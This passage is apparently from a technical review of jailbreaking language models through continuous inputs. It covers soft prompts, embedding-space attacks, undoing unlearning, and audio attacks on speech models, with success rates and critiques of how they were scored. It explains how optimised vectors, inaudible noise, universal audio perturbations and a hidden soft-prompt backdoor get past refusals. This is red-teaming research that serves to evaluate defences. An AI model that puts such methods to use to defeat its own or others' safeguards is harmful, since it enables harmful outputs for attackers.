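The proof builds a transformer for which finding the prompt amounts to solving a standard logic puzzle, so the theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't imply that jailbreaking a particular chat model with words is hard, and Yu and colleagues note that optimisation does find effective word prompts in practice. The theorem also doesn't imply that finding a soft prompt is always easy, because gradients help the search but don't guarantee that it reaches the best prompt.

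Word prompts are also limited in what they can make a model say, which Yu and colleagues call incompleteness. For some sets of questions, no transformer exists that word prompts of reasonable length can steer to every possible set of answers. Long prompts fail because they outweigh the question, so the model starts to give the same answer to different questions. Short prompts fail because there are too few of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ ten-token prompts but 50,000²⁰ twenty-token replies. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt gives one reply to a given question, so ten-token prompts can produce at most one in every 50,000¹⁰ of those replies.

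Earlier theorems showed that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite set of answers. Yu and colleagues caution that those theorems assume different settings, including changes to the embedding layer, so the two sets of results don't compare words and vectors on the same fixed model. The coin experiment makes that comparison on a very small scale, and vectors did better than words.

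### Counting the tokens that a vector controls

Just as there are only so many short prompts, there are only so many vectors, because computers store each number in a limited number of bits. But a vector has far more bits than a token. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) turned this observation into a formula and tested it on eight language models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

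Fort had white-box access and could change the first *a* vectors of the input without any limit on size. The weights and the rest of the input stayed fixed. The goal was to make the model continue with a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, and an attempt succeeded only if every token was correct. Let *t*_max be the length at which half the attempts succeed. Fort found that it grows in proportion to the number of vectors:

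*t*_max = κ*a*

Here κ is the number of output tokens that one input vector controls. A vector of *d* numbers stored at *p* bits each contains *dp* bits. (This *d* is the width of the language model's input, written *D* in the Ultravox example.) Picking one token from a vocabulary of *V* takes log₂ *V* bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input for every bit of output, then

κ = *dp* / (χ log₂ *V*)

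For Pythia-70M, the smallest model in its family, the values are close to *d* = 512, *p* = 16, *V* = 50,000 and χ = 22. With these values, one vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible settings. (The paper gives the exponent as 2,048 at one point, which doesn't match its other figures.) Each output token takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits to specify. If every input bit controlled one output bit, a vector would control 8,192 / 15.6 ≈ 525 tokens. Dividing by χ reduces this to about 24 tokens.

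Fort's measured value for this model is also about 24, but the match is not evidence for the formula, because Fort calculated χ from the measurement. Comparing different models is a fairer test, and it shows that the formula is a rough guide. χ should be the same for every model, but it ranged from 15 to 25 across the five Pythia models and was about 27 for Phi-1.5, 29 for TinyStories and 49 for Phi-1. The formula also predicts that wider models give an attacker more control per vector, yet κ was 128 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and 105 for the wider 2.8-billion one.

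The proportional relationship within a model has better support. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, Fort changed the number of vectors, allowed changes to only a fraction of each vector's numbers, or required one change to work in several contexts at once. Each time, the length of text that could be controlled rose and fell roughly as predicted. For instance, if a single change has to force different texts in two contexts, each text can be only half as long.

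For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token text. The search tried every vocabulary entry at each position and kept the best. Forcing one chosen output token took about 12 replaced tokens, and forcing four took about 33, so the ratio settled at around 8 replaced tokens per output token.

| What the attacker chooses (Pythia-70M, 2023) | Bits in each item | Output tokens controlled per item | Input bits per output bit |
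|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 15.6 | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| One input vector | 8,192 | 24.2 | 21.7 |

A vector therefore controlled about 200 times as much output as a token. This advantage comes from having about 525 times as many bits. Tokens controlled more output per bit, which makes sense for a model trained only on tokens. The search for tokens never revised an earlier choice, so it may have missed better combinations, and the 8 tokens Fort needed may not be the minimum. Fort still describes tokenization as a powerful defence because it removes most of the attacker's options, and warns that letting models take in images as vectors restores them. The same warning applies to continuous audio input.

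Fort also saw no loss of control when up to 100 random tokens separated the altered vector from the output. With about 2,000 tokens between them, one vector still determined around 8 tokens of output. Text placed after a recording would therefore not be enough to cancel the recording's influence, at least in a model of that size.

### One vector, 1,568 tokens

Larger models can reproduce much more text from a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) searched for input vectors that would each make a frozen model reproduce a passage from a book. The limit was 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, and 80 for Pythia-160M. Llama did equally well on fan fiction published after its release, so it wasn't just recalling text from its training.

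Part of the length comes from the model's own knowledge of language, since Llama can often guess the next word from the start of a sentence. On randomly chosen words, which it can't predict this way, the limit dropped to 792 tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, it removed between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, whether the text was a novel or a random list. The vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits in total, so it took about 14 bits of input to produce each bit of output. The ratio was broadly similar for Fort's smaller models, although the two measurements differ. The amount of text reproduced also grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 for one vector.

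For their headline figure, Kuratov and colleagues counted a passage as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens, and they supplied the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. But a model writing on its own has to continue from whatever it has already written. In *Progressive Cramming* (July 2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues reported a test with Llama-3.1-8B in which vectors that scored 99.1% by the earlier method reproduced only 0.4% of the text when the model wrote unaided. The few errors under the earlier method were almost all in the first two tokens, and a wrong start ruined everything after it.

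Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the target one token at a time and accepted only perfect reproduction. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly, with a standard deviation of 380. The correction therefore changes the reliability of the earlier result more than its size.

The average rose to 1,697 tokens when the search kept each vector within 256 dimensions, but the search also chose which dimensions to use for each text. In a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the team fixed a set of 256 dimensions that had worked for 50 passages and tried it on 50 new ones. The average fell from 742 tokens to 8.7. The directions an attacker can move in matter at least as much as how many there are, and an adapter fixes those directions in advance.

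A vector that reproduces a text perfectly can also damage the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues. With the passage alone, the model got 61.9% right. When they placed a vector optimised to reproduce that passage before the text, accuracy fell to 40.8% (guessing would give 25%). On a test that required written answers, the model produced almost nothing that could be scored. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came from the vector's optimised content.

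To locate the cause, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the rest of the model from attending to the vector in selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the passage. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector drew the most attention, made little difference to either. The vector seems to set the model on a fixed course early in its computation. They call this brittle steering, as opposed to storing the passage's meaning in a form the model can use.

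### What this capacity implies for refusals

To force a model to output an exact text, an attacker must already have that text, so using a vector to make the model recite dangerous instructions gives the attacker no new information. Exact control could still do real harm where software acts on the model's output, because the attacker could dictate a command. Removing a refusal is different because the attacker only has to get the model to answer, and the model supplies the content.

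Removing a refusal takes far fewer bits than forcing random text. Suppose a model complies with a certain request once in a thousand attempts. Making compliance nearly certain takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, while forcing 24 random tokens takes about 375, and the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B supplied more than 4,500. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to protect a refusal from someone who can set even one input vector freely. However, the number of bits does not measure how hard the right vector is to find, and a model's refusals could in principle be harder to override than its other behavior.

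The known limits of soft prompts offer little protection either. Genewein and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, report that tuned prompts can bring out skills a model already has but cannot teach it new ones. But every chat model can already answer questions, and does so whenever a request is harmless.

An attacker may find it harder to keep the model's answers useful than to stop it from refusing. A vector crammed with an exact text makes the model reproduce that text but disables nearly everything else it can do, so the model would no longer refuse, but it couldn't give competent help either. Prompt tuning shows that this damage is avoidable, since Lester and colleagues' largest model performed as well with a soft prompt as after full retraining. Whether the damage occurs depends on what the vector is optimized for. Attacks that set the input vectors of text models directly have removed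 refusals and still drawn out harmful answers. However, those attacks, like all the experiments above, could use any vectors, including ones that no sound could produce.

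## What happened when text models were attacked through their embeddings?

An embedding-space attack sets a language model's input vectors directly instead of deriving them from text or audio. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of such attacks on refusals. The researchers gave four open models 520 harmful requests and placed 1, 5 or 20 extra vectors after each one. They used white-box access to search for vectors, with no limit on their values, that would make the model comply. This was in effect prompt tuning with a hostile aim, since the model's weights and the request's embeddings stayed fixed.

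The study describes the four models, all from 2023, as safety-aligned, but that is clearly true only of Llama 2, a chat model. Vicuna had no safety training, as the SALMONN results already showed. The Mistral model was the base version, released without refusal training. LlamaGuard is a safety classifier that wasn't built to answer requests. So only the Llama 2 results really test whether the vectors could overcome refusals.

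### Three ways to count a success

Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They reported three different rates on that basis:

- The any-attempt rate counts a request if any of the replies collected during the search passed. The team checked 20 replies per request.
- The first-affirmative rate uses only the reply from the moment when the model first opened by agreeing.
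- The final-attack rate applies when a single set of vectors has to work for every request. It uses only the vectors with which the search ended.

The ranges below cover attacks with 1, 5 and 20 vectors.

| Model (all 2023) | Separate attack per request: any attempt | Separate attack per request: first affirmative | One attack for all requests: any attempt | One attack for all requests: final attack |
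|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.4–100% | 53.8–68.5% | 98.1–99.6% | 79.4–95.6% |
| LlamaGuard | 100% | 94.6–96.0% | 98.5–100% | 95.6–97.1% |
| Mistral | 99.4–100% | 93.1–98.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna | 97.9–99.4% | 93.3–93.7% | 97.7–98.1% | 71.2–87.1% |

In the best-known result, attacks on single requests succeeded in at least one attempt for 99.4% to 100% of requests, taking the highest rate for each model. Against Llama 2, that rate was 100% with 20 vectors and 89.4% with one. When only the model's first affirmative reply was counted, the rate never exceeded 68.5%.

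The rates differ partly because a model that starts by agreeing can still refuse a sentence later. A longer search has more chances to find vectors that keep the model agreeing for the whole reply. But Schwinn and colleagues found that the final vectors did worse than some earlier ones, perhaps because the search had fitted the opening words of agreement too closely.

Counting the best of many replies also magnifies any mistakes the judge makes. A nonsensical reply passes because it contains no refusal phrase. If one reply in ten passed by accident, 20 independent replies would include at least one such pass 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Replies from a single search resemble one another, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but it still raises the any-attempt rate.

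Part of the effect may not come from the added vectors. According to the study's appendix, the team judged the text that came after the request, the vectors and the agreeing opening, so they may have supplied that opening instead of waiting for the model to write it. Supplying an opening often weakens refusals on its own.

### One attack for many requests

The same vectors can work on requests they weren't optimised for. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set on 130 of the requests and tried it on the other 390. The any-attempt rate was at least 97.7% for all four models. With the final vectors alone, Llama 2 complied with 89.7% of the unseen requests when the attack used one vector and 66.9% when it used 20.

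The vectors therefore seem to have changed how readily the model answered in general. They probably did not just make it produce a prepared answer, as the vectors in the cramming experiments did. However, soft prompts found on one model usually fail on others.

### Are the replies coherent and useful?

Schwinn and colleagues measured the replies' perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts the text. All four models' replies had lower perplexity under attack than normally, so the attack didn't produce random strings. A toxicity classifier also gave significantly higher scores to the replies produced under attack for every model except Vicuna.

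Neither measurement shows that the replies were useful. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, because it is easy to predict. In one published example, the request concerned a murder, but the reply was a fluent and harmful guide to fraud. The team did not check whether any instructions were correct, and they acknowledge that the attack might make a model make more things up.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, judged the replies more strictly. They repeated the attack on six chat models released between 2023 and early 2025 and let each model write a full reply. They counted the attack as successful only if the reply contained no refusal, stayed on the subject of the request, and was classified as harmful by Llama Guard 3. The average success rate was 56.89%. On Llama 2, the rate was 74%, compared with nearly 100% under the original scoring. A more careful attacker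 might have done better, since the team ran the attack at its default settings as a comparison for one of its own.

### Newer attacks and newer models

Yuan and colleagues proposed a much narrower attack. They changed only the embeddings of the words that made a request dangerous, and shifted only one number in each. The typed text and the model's weights stayed the same. Across six models, the attack succeeded on an average of 96.43% of 150 requests. The rate was above 98% on five of the models and lower on Gemma-7B, a 2024 model.

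That average isn't directly comparable with the 56.89%. The new attack tried about 42 inputs per request on average, and 167 on Gemma, stopping as soon as the judge classified a reply as harmful. The success rate was based on the same judge's classifications. A search that stops this way will tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as real successes.

The model refused when the shift in the embeddings was small. As the shift grew, the model gave some harmful answers and some replies that were only partly on topic. With still larger shifts, its replies were unrelated to the request or unreadable. A model can therefore stop refusing while still following the request, but only within a limited range of inputs.

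Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, found a similar pattern without optimising the vectors. They added random noise to the embeddings of a typed request, left the weights alone, and tried again with fresh noise if the model refused. Harmful replies became more common as the noise grew, then less common as more of the output turned into nonsense. For comparison, they ran the optimised attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* and typed the same 100 requests without any attack.

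| Model | Typed request, no attack | Optimised vectors | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 8% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B (2024) | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B (2025) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 99% | 70% | 100% |

In the first two columns, a request counts as a success if any of 20 replies was harmful. The noise attack got more than 20 tries when it needed them. On Qwen2.5, it had succeeded on 93% of requests after 20 tries, and the hardest request took 160. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the replies, and nonsense did not count as a success. The team read every reply that the model labelled unsafe.

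Retrying alone doesn't explain the results, because 20 tries without noise got past Llama 3.1's refusals on only 8% of the requests. So vectors that defeat a refusal can't be very rare near the embeddings of a typed request, at least in these models. But the noise changed every embedding in the prompt, in every direction, which is more freedom than an audio adapter allows.

Some of the successes are also less alarming than the benchmark's "harmful" label suggests. Three requests that only noise could get past Llama 3.1 asked for stock recommendations, a treatment plan for AIDS and a guide to treating schizophrenia. Answering these is much less dangerous than giving instructions for an attack.

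Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, applied a linear transformation to the embeddings to weaken the dimensions linked to harmful content. The attack succeeded on an average of 88.61% of requests across five open models, and on 77.39% for versions with extra safety training.

Embedding-space attacks fared worst in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that measures usefulness most carefully. It tested 21 open models, including Llama 3 models from 2024 and Qwen3 models from 2025. It scored each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness, and excluded any attack that lowered a model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Under those rules, it describes the embedding-space attack's effect on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as comparatively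 mild.

They had good reason to limit the loss of accuracy. When they retrained Qwen3-8B to be as harmful as possible without that limit, its accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%. A model that inaccurate might agree to every request but give a criminal little useful help.

Embedding-space attacks bypass refusals "almost completely" only under some conditions. The phrase describes the best of many attempts, mostly on small models, and sometimes with a judge that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Stricter tests of optimised vectors on models that refuse reliably found success rates such as 74% for Llama 2 and 58% for Llama 3.1. Those are still serious failures, since Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies to only 8% of the same requests without an attack.

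Differences of this size can also come from the software. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing jailbreaks, raised the success of one text-based attack on Llama 2 by up to 28% just by correcting errors in how earlier programs prepared the input. And most of the models in these tests have fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the current Ultravox uses a backbone with 355 billion.

### Recovering facts that training should have removed

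A chosen input can undo other behaviours besides refusals. Developers sometimes train a model further to make it forget certain facts, which is called unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 from 2023 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers and added vectors to them, again without changing any weights. They optimised the vectors only to make the model more likely to begin an answer, and made sure that the opening didn't give the answer away.

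Without the attack, the unlearned model answered 3.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original Llama 2. With the attack, the unlearned model gave the right answer at least once for up to 30.9% of the questions, including answers that the team read out of its intermediate layers. Counting only its ordinary output, the figure was up to 25.5%.

Much of this recovery came from asking each question many times. With no attack, 100 random samples per question produced correct answers to 27.8% of the questions. The attack vectors did raise the share of individual replies that were correct, from 3.6% with random sampling to 9.7% when the attack had triggered an agreeing opening. A second test used models that had learned and then unlearned facts about invented writers. The attack roughly doubled the overlap between these models' answers and the correct ones, from 0.28 or less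 to as much as 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Attacks like these can make a model output facts it never learned. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised vectors to make Llama models from 2023 and 2024 output the exact answers about the invented writers. This took about three vectors on average, whether the model had unlearned the facts, still knew them, or had never seen them. The team had to supply the answers to find the vectors, so getting them back is not evidence of what the model remembered.

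The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the Harry Potter test, because the opening did not contain the answer. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the further precaution of requiring each attack to work for any question, which leaves the attack little room to store individual answers.

### Why not simply retrain the model?

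Anyone who can set a model's input vectors usually has its weights, and could remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further. Schwinn and colleagues argued that their attack was the better option. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful conversations gave a success rate of 88.8% on 390 requests, while a single set of optimised vectors reached 93.6% and needed less memory.

However, they tried only one version of fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for each attack on each model, fine-tuning scored well above the other attacks, with average harmfulness scores of 0.81 to 0.84 for its strongest forms. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise describes fine-tuning as the most expressive class of attack, although simpler methods also defeat current safeguards. Someone who has downloaded an open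 model can already fine-tune it, so embedding-space attacks add little to the threat.

Soft prompts supplied by third parties are a supply-chain risk because people can be exposed to them without choosing to attack anything. In *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*, Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) hid a soft prompt in a copy of Vicuna-7B, which then refused only 4 of 100 harmful requests.

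For hostile audio, these attacks are useful mainly as a stress test. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so it can't show which inputs would defeat the original model's refusals. An embedding-space attack leaves the model unchanged and searches for such inputs. Che and colleagues compare this kind of testing to the engineering practice of requiring a building to withstand several times its expected load.

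How well a model resists embedding attacks gives some indication of how well it resists text attacks. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested 33 open models, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. They consider embedding attacks impractical in the real world, where most attackers can only send text. But models that did badly against these attacks also tended to do badly against a set of six text attacks, and the embedding test took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 29 minutes for the text attacks. Simply typing the harmful requests predicted the models' ranking even better, provided at least 50 requests were used. Che and colleagues found a similar link across 65 versions of Llama 3 that had unlearned hazardous biology. The link was weaker for secret attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute, and they tested only nine models trained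 to refuse, too few to settle whether it holds for jailbreaks.

The connection with sound is a matter of logic. An attacker who controls only the audio is confined to the reachable set, whereas an embedding-space attack can use any vectors. If both attackers fill the same positions in the same prompt, then:

best possible attack through sound ≤ best possible embedding-space attack

If no choice of vectors could defeat a model's refusals, then no recording, image or other continuous input could either. Nobody has shown that any of the models above can resist every choice of vectors, including the models trained against such attacks.

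A measured success rate may be below the upper limit, because a search can miss the best vectors. On Mistral-7B, optimised vectors got harmful replies to 70% of requests, but typing the requests with no attack got harmful replies to 99%. Typed text also becomes a sequence of vectors, so the best possible embedding-space attack on that model must succeed at least 99% of the time.

A successful embedding-space attack also doesn't establish that a sound could do the same. A short clip can supply enough vectors, since Ultravox turns four seconds of audio into 25 and Schwinn's team never needed more than 20. But these experiments leave open whether any recording can produce vectors that work.

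## How much of that control can an attacker get through sound?

An attacker who controls only the audio has to produce every input vector by way of a recording. If a recording has *N* samples, each a number between −1 and 1, the reachable set is

*R* = { *A*(*a*) : *a* ∈ [−1, 1]ᴺ }

where *A* is again the encoder and adapter together. The best possible embedding-space attack sets a ceiling for what sound can do, and speech provides a floor, because anyone can read a jailbreak aloud.

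### What narrows the reachable set

With Llama 3.3 70B as the backbone, Ultravox turns the four-second question into 25 input vectors of 8,192 numbers each. An attacker who could edit those vectors directly could set all 25 × 8,192 = 204,800 numbers freely. An attacker using sound can only change the vectors through the spectrogram, which holds 128 × 400 = 51,200 numbers. The adapter's narrowest layer happens to impose the same limit, since 25 × 2,048 is also 51,200. The attacker using sound therefore has at most a quarter as many degrees of freedom.

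The true fraction is smaller. The spectrogram's windows overlap, so many grids of 51,200 numbers don't correspond to any sound. And because the encoder learned to extract speech, it probably responds weakly to differences that don't help with that.

The cramming experiments showed that how much control remains depends on which dimensions are available as well as how many. An adapter's dimensions come from training it to carry speech, so they may not suit an attacker.

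An attacker who wants to avoid notice may have to keep any change to a recording too quiet to hear. This confines them to a smaller set inside *R* but still leaves a lot of freedom. A standard recording stores each sample as one of 65,536 levels. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) found that listeners couldn't hear added noise that moved each sample by at most 0.001, or about 32 levels up or down. Each sample can then take 65 values, or about 6 bits, so at 16,000 samples per second, one second of inaudible noise can carry about 96,000 bits. The encoder discards much of this, but making a model comply may take only about 10 bits.

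Playing a sound through a loudspeaker in a room also limits the attacker's control. The walls reflect the sound and the microphone picks up other noise, so the recording that reaches the model differs from the original in ways the attacker can't fully predict.

### Why sound is easier to optimise than words

An attacker can change a waveform in tiny steps, rather than by whole tokens as in a typed prompt. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how a slight change to each audio sample would affect the reply, because a gradient can pass through every step from the waveform to the next-token probabilities.

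Tiny changes also add up. A four-second recording has 64,000 samples. If an attacker moves each one by 0.001 in whichever direction helps the attack, the predicted effect is the same as that of moving a single typical sample by 64, which is 32 times its whole range. The prediction is accurate only for small changes, but it explains how inaudible noise can have a large effect.

### From speech recognition to universal perturbations

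Speech recognisers were the first targets. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that a recogniser transcribed them as any phrase they chose. The same year, one team used the limits of human hearing to hide such changes, and another embedded commands in songs. In 2019 Qin and colleagues made the changes harder to notice and more resistant to distortion, while Neekhara and colleagues found universal perturbations, each of which disrupted the transcription of many recordings. In 2024 Raina and colleagues attacked Whisper by placing a short universal sound before the speech. By then researchers had also begun to attack language models that take in audio. Jailbreaking such a model is harder in one respect, because the attacker must get it to write a harmful answer of its own rather than just output a chosen transcript.

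### 178 attacks on one model

Gupta and colleagues ran 178 experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of SALMONN, a 2023 model. They had white-box access and kept the weights fixed. In each run, they optimised a recording to make hateful language more likely in general, then combined it with typed harmful prompts. The attacker therefore controlled both the sound and the text in most of these tests.

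SALMONN's backbone seldom refuses requests, so the team used 140 prompts that the model had declined to answer without the audio, 20 in each of seven categories. A second language model judged the replies, and the team also checked them by hand. The judge's instructions were broad enough to count a false claim or a political opinion as toxic, so some of the successful attacks may have produced only mild replies.

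The highest success rate was 65% (13 of the 20 prompts), for hatred towards the groups that the optimisation had targeted. The recordings also drew harmful replies in categories that it had not targeted. SALMONN still answered nearly all of 20 simple reasoning questions correctly, whereas the crammed vectors had disabled most of a model's other abilities.

The team tried three ways of concealing an attack:

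- A limit on how far each sample could move gave an average success rate of 17.7%.
- Noise confined to certain frequencies gave 14%.
- A short burst of noise before an unaltered recording gave 15.4%.

The best inaudible attack succeeded on about 55% of prompts, but that was the best of many runs. An average concealed attack worked on about one prompt in six.

Stricter concealment did not generally weaken the attacks. With the limit on sample changes and with the short burst, the strictest setting produced the strongest attack. Any noise allowed under a strict limit on sample changes is also allowed under a looser one, so the searches under the looser limits must have missed stronger attacks. Some of these rates therefore understate what sound can do to this model.

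The attacks also worked on recordings the team hadn't used in the optimisation. The team optimised a one-second burst of noise to work when placed before any of four recordings, then tested it before a fifth. Across the five choices of fifth recording, the success rate averaged 28.3% and ranged from 20% to 36.7%. A burst optimised on all five recordings and used alone reached 40%. It also produced toxic replies to 14 of 24 harmless prompts.

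Random noise succeeded on 8% of prompts without any optimisation. Some of the model's refusals were evidently so fragile that almost any disturbance could break them. Optimisation that started from silence never reached a success rate above 10%, whereas starting from random noise led to rates above 30%.

Playing the attacks aloud removed much of their effect. The team played nine of them in a quiet room and re-recorded them on an iPhone, and their average success rate fell by 17.2 percentage points, from 30.0% to about 13%, which is not far above the rate for random noise. One inaudible attack fell from 56.7% to 13.3%. Noise-removal software lowered the average by 9.4 points and inserting brief gaps in the sound lowered it by 7.2, but filtering out the highest and lowest frequencies made little difference. The team had not optimised any of these attacks to survive playback.

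### Speech hidden in the noise

SALMONN uses Whisper's encoder, so Gupta and colleagues could run the full Whisper model on each recording to see what speech it transcribed. When they put no limit on the noise, the transcripts often turned into hostile first-person speech. One recording began as a song with the words "Perfect Love". After some optimisation, Whisper transcribed it as a man declaring himself a bigot, though a human listener would not have heard those words. Another SALMONN component, which labels kinds of sound, also tended to classify the noise as speech. At several points in the optimisation, the success rate jumped just as the transcript became more unpleasant.

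These unconstrained attacks may therefore work partly as hidden prompts. If the noise conveys a hateful persona in words, typing the same words might have a similar effect, and the attack would depend less on vectors that text can't produce. The team doesn't report typing the transcripts as a test, so it is unknown how much the words contribute.

The inaudible attacks need a different explanation, because Whisper transcribed all of those recordings correctly. The attacks still succeeded on at least 7% of prompts, and in some cases on 40% or more. A filter that checks only the transcript would miss them.

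### One perturbation for many requests

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested eight continuous-input models from 2023 and 2024, again with white-box access and fixed weights. In one set of tests, the attacker was the user and controlled the whole recording, adding noise to a harmful spoken request. The researchers compared noise made for a single request with a universal perturbation made for many requests and tested on others. They tried each recording ten times.

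| Model | Noise made for each request: average try | Noise made for each request: any of ten | Universal perturbation: average try | Universal perturbation: any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN (2023) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-Audio (2023) | 82.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Mini-Omni2 (2024) | 48.7% | 78.3% | 50.9% | 73.9% |
| LLaSM (2023) | 85.8% | 97.7% | 44.0% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA-Omni (2024) | 53.6% | 53.6% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
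| Mini-Omni (2024) | 40.3% | 70.0% | 35.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 83.6% | 90.0% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| BLSP (2023) | 69.2% | 69.2% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The study's main result for universal perturbations is a success rate of at least 73% on Qwen-Audio, whichever method of concealment the attacker used. The table shows that universal perturbations did much worse on several other models.

The highest rates also seem to come from very few requests. The team started with 50 and left out any that a model answered without an attack. For attacks transferred from other models, the any-of-ten rates they give are all multiples of one eighth for Qwen-Audio and one third for SALMONN. This suggests that only about eight requests remained for Qwen-Audio and three for SALMONN. Qwen2-Audio refused far more of the requests before any attack, so its results are more informative. For that model, a universal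 perturbation was less than half as effective as noise made for each request.

In the other tests, the attacker was a bystander who could only play a sound after someone else had asked an ordinary question, and who didn't know the question in advance. The success rate was close to 100% on most models when the team made a separate sound for each question, and sounds lasting half a second were often enough. The goal was to make the model reply with one fixed, rude sentence, so the result is closer to the experiments in which input vectors dictated a text than to the removal of a refusal.

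Chen and colleagues used audible sounds but hid their purpose by disguising them as music, sound effects or harmless speech, or by speeding them up. Thirty people who listened to samples judged that 90% of the sounds disguised as music or sound effects contained no instructions. The noise could be as loud as the recording format allowed, so these results don't show how well inaudible attacks work.

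The team also tested playback in a fairly noisy room with traffic and conversation outside. In the bystander tests on Qwen-Audio, sounds optimised without accounting for echo failed completely, even with no limit on the noise. Sounds optimised to account for echo worked at least once in ten tries for 70% or 100% of questions, depending on where the loudspeakers stood. Across the eight models, this success rate was between 94% and 100% at one metre and between 30% and 70% at three metres.

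### Do attackers need to optimise the sound at all?

JALMBench, the benchmark of twelve audio models, reports an average success rate of 96.2% for an attack called AdvWave. Peng and colleagues used a version of AdvWave that only rewords the request, so this figure is not evidence about optimised sound. A language model rewrote each request for up to 30 rounds, and a synthetic voice read out the results. The attacker needed no access to the weights.

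They also ran a white-box version, which does optimise the audio, on three models. The rate of harmful replies rose from 7.3% to 82.9% for Qwen2-Audio (2024), from 20.7% to 72.4% for SpeechGPT (2023), and from 58.9% to 88.2% for LLaMA-Omni (2024). The team did not try to conceal these sounds. The Qwen2-Audio result is the most informative, because that model refused nearly all the same requests in plain speech.

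The attack that tries 40 persuasive wordings worked almost as well as AdvWave, with an average success rate of 90.4% for spoken requests. In the two 2024 systems with frozen backbones, freezing preserved the backbones' weakness to persuasion along with their refusals, and the attack worked about as well in writing as in speech. It succeeded against DiVA for 88.0% of typed requests and 87.4% of spoken ones, and against Freeze-Omni for 87.0% and 95.9%.

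Another attack places examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. DiVA resisted it completely, whether it was typed or spoken, but against Freeze-Omni it succeeded 0% of the time when typed and 98.4% when spoken. This difference isn't clean evidence that a frozen backbone can fail on speech alone. Freeze-Omni accepts typed text only as part of its standing instructions, so the typed and spoken versions occupied different places in the prompt. Some of the spoken successes may also have been replies to the examples instead of the request, a mistake Chen and colleagues saw Qwen2-Audio make.

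Text jailbreaks don't always work when read aloud. When Chen and colleagues had a synthetic voice read out five kinds of text jailbreak, the average success rate on models that process sound directly was 9.1%, compared with 42.7% for text. Many of the prompts took between 40 seconds and more than two minutes to read, while a Whisper encoder accepts only 30 seconds. Others relied on punctuation or invented words that the voice couldn't pronounce. Speech alone therefore gives an attacker a lot of control through short, natural requests, but little through long or garbled ones.

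### What the attacks cost

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by whether they alter the words, the way a voice speaks them, the waveform, or the model's internal representation of the sound. It then compares several attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests. The attacker supplied only audio and had no knowledge of the weights.

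| Attack | Average success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 11.2 |
| Jailbreak instructions read aloud | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| Up to 20 edits of the waveform, such as echo or changes of speed | 22.3% | 58.5 |
| Fictional or role-playing frame | 37.6% | 11.9 |
| Up to 20 changes of voice, accent, emotion or language | 45.8% | 74.8 |

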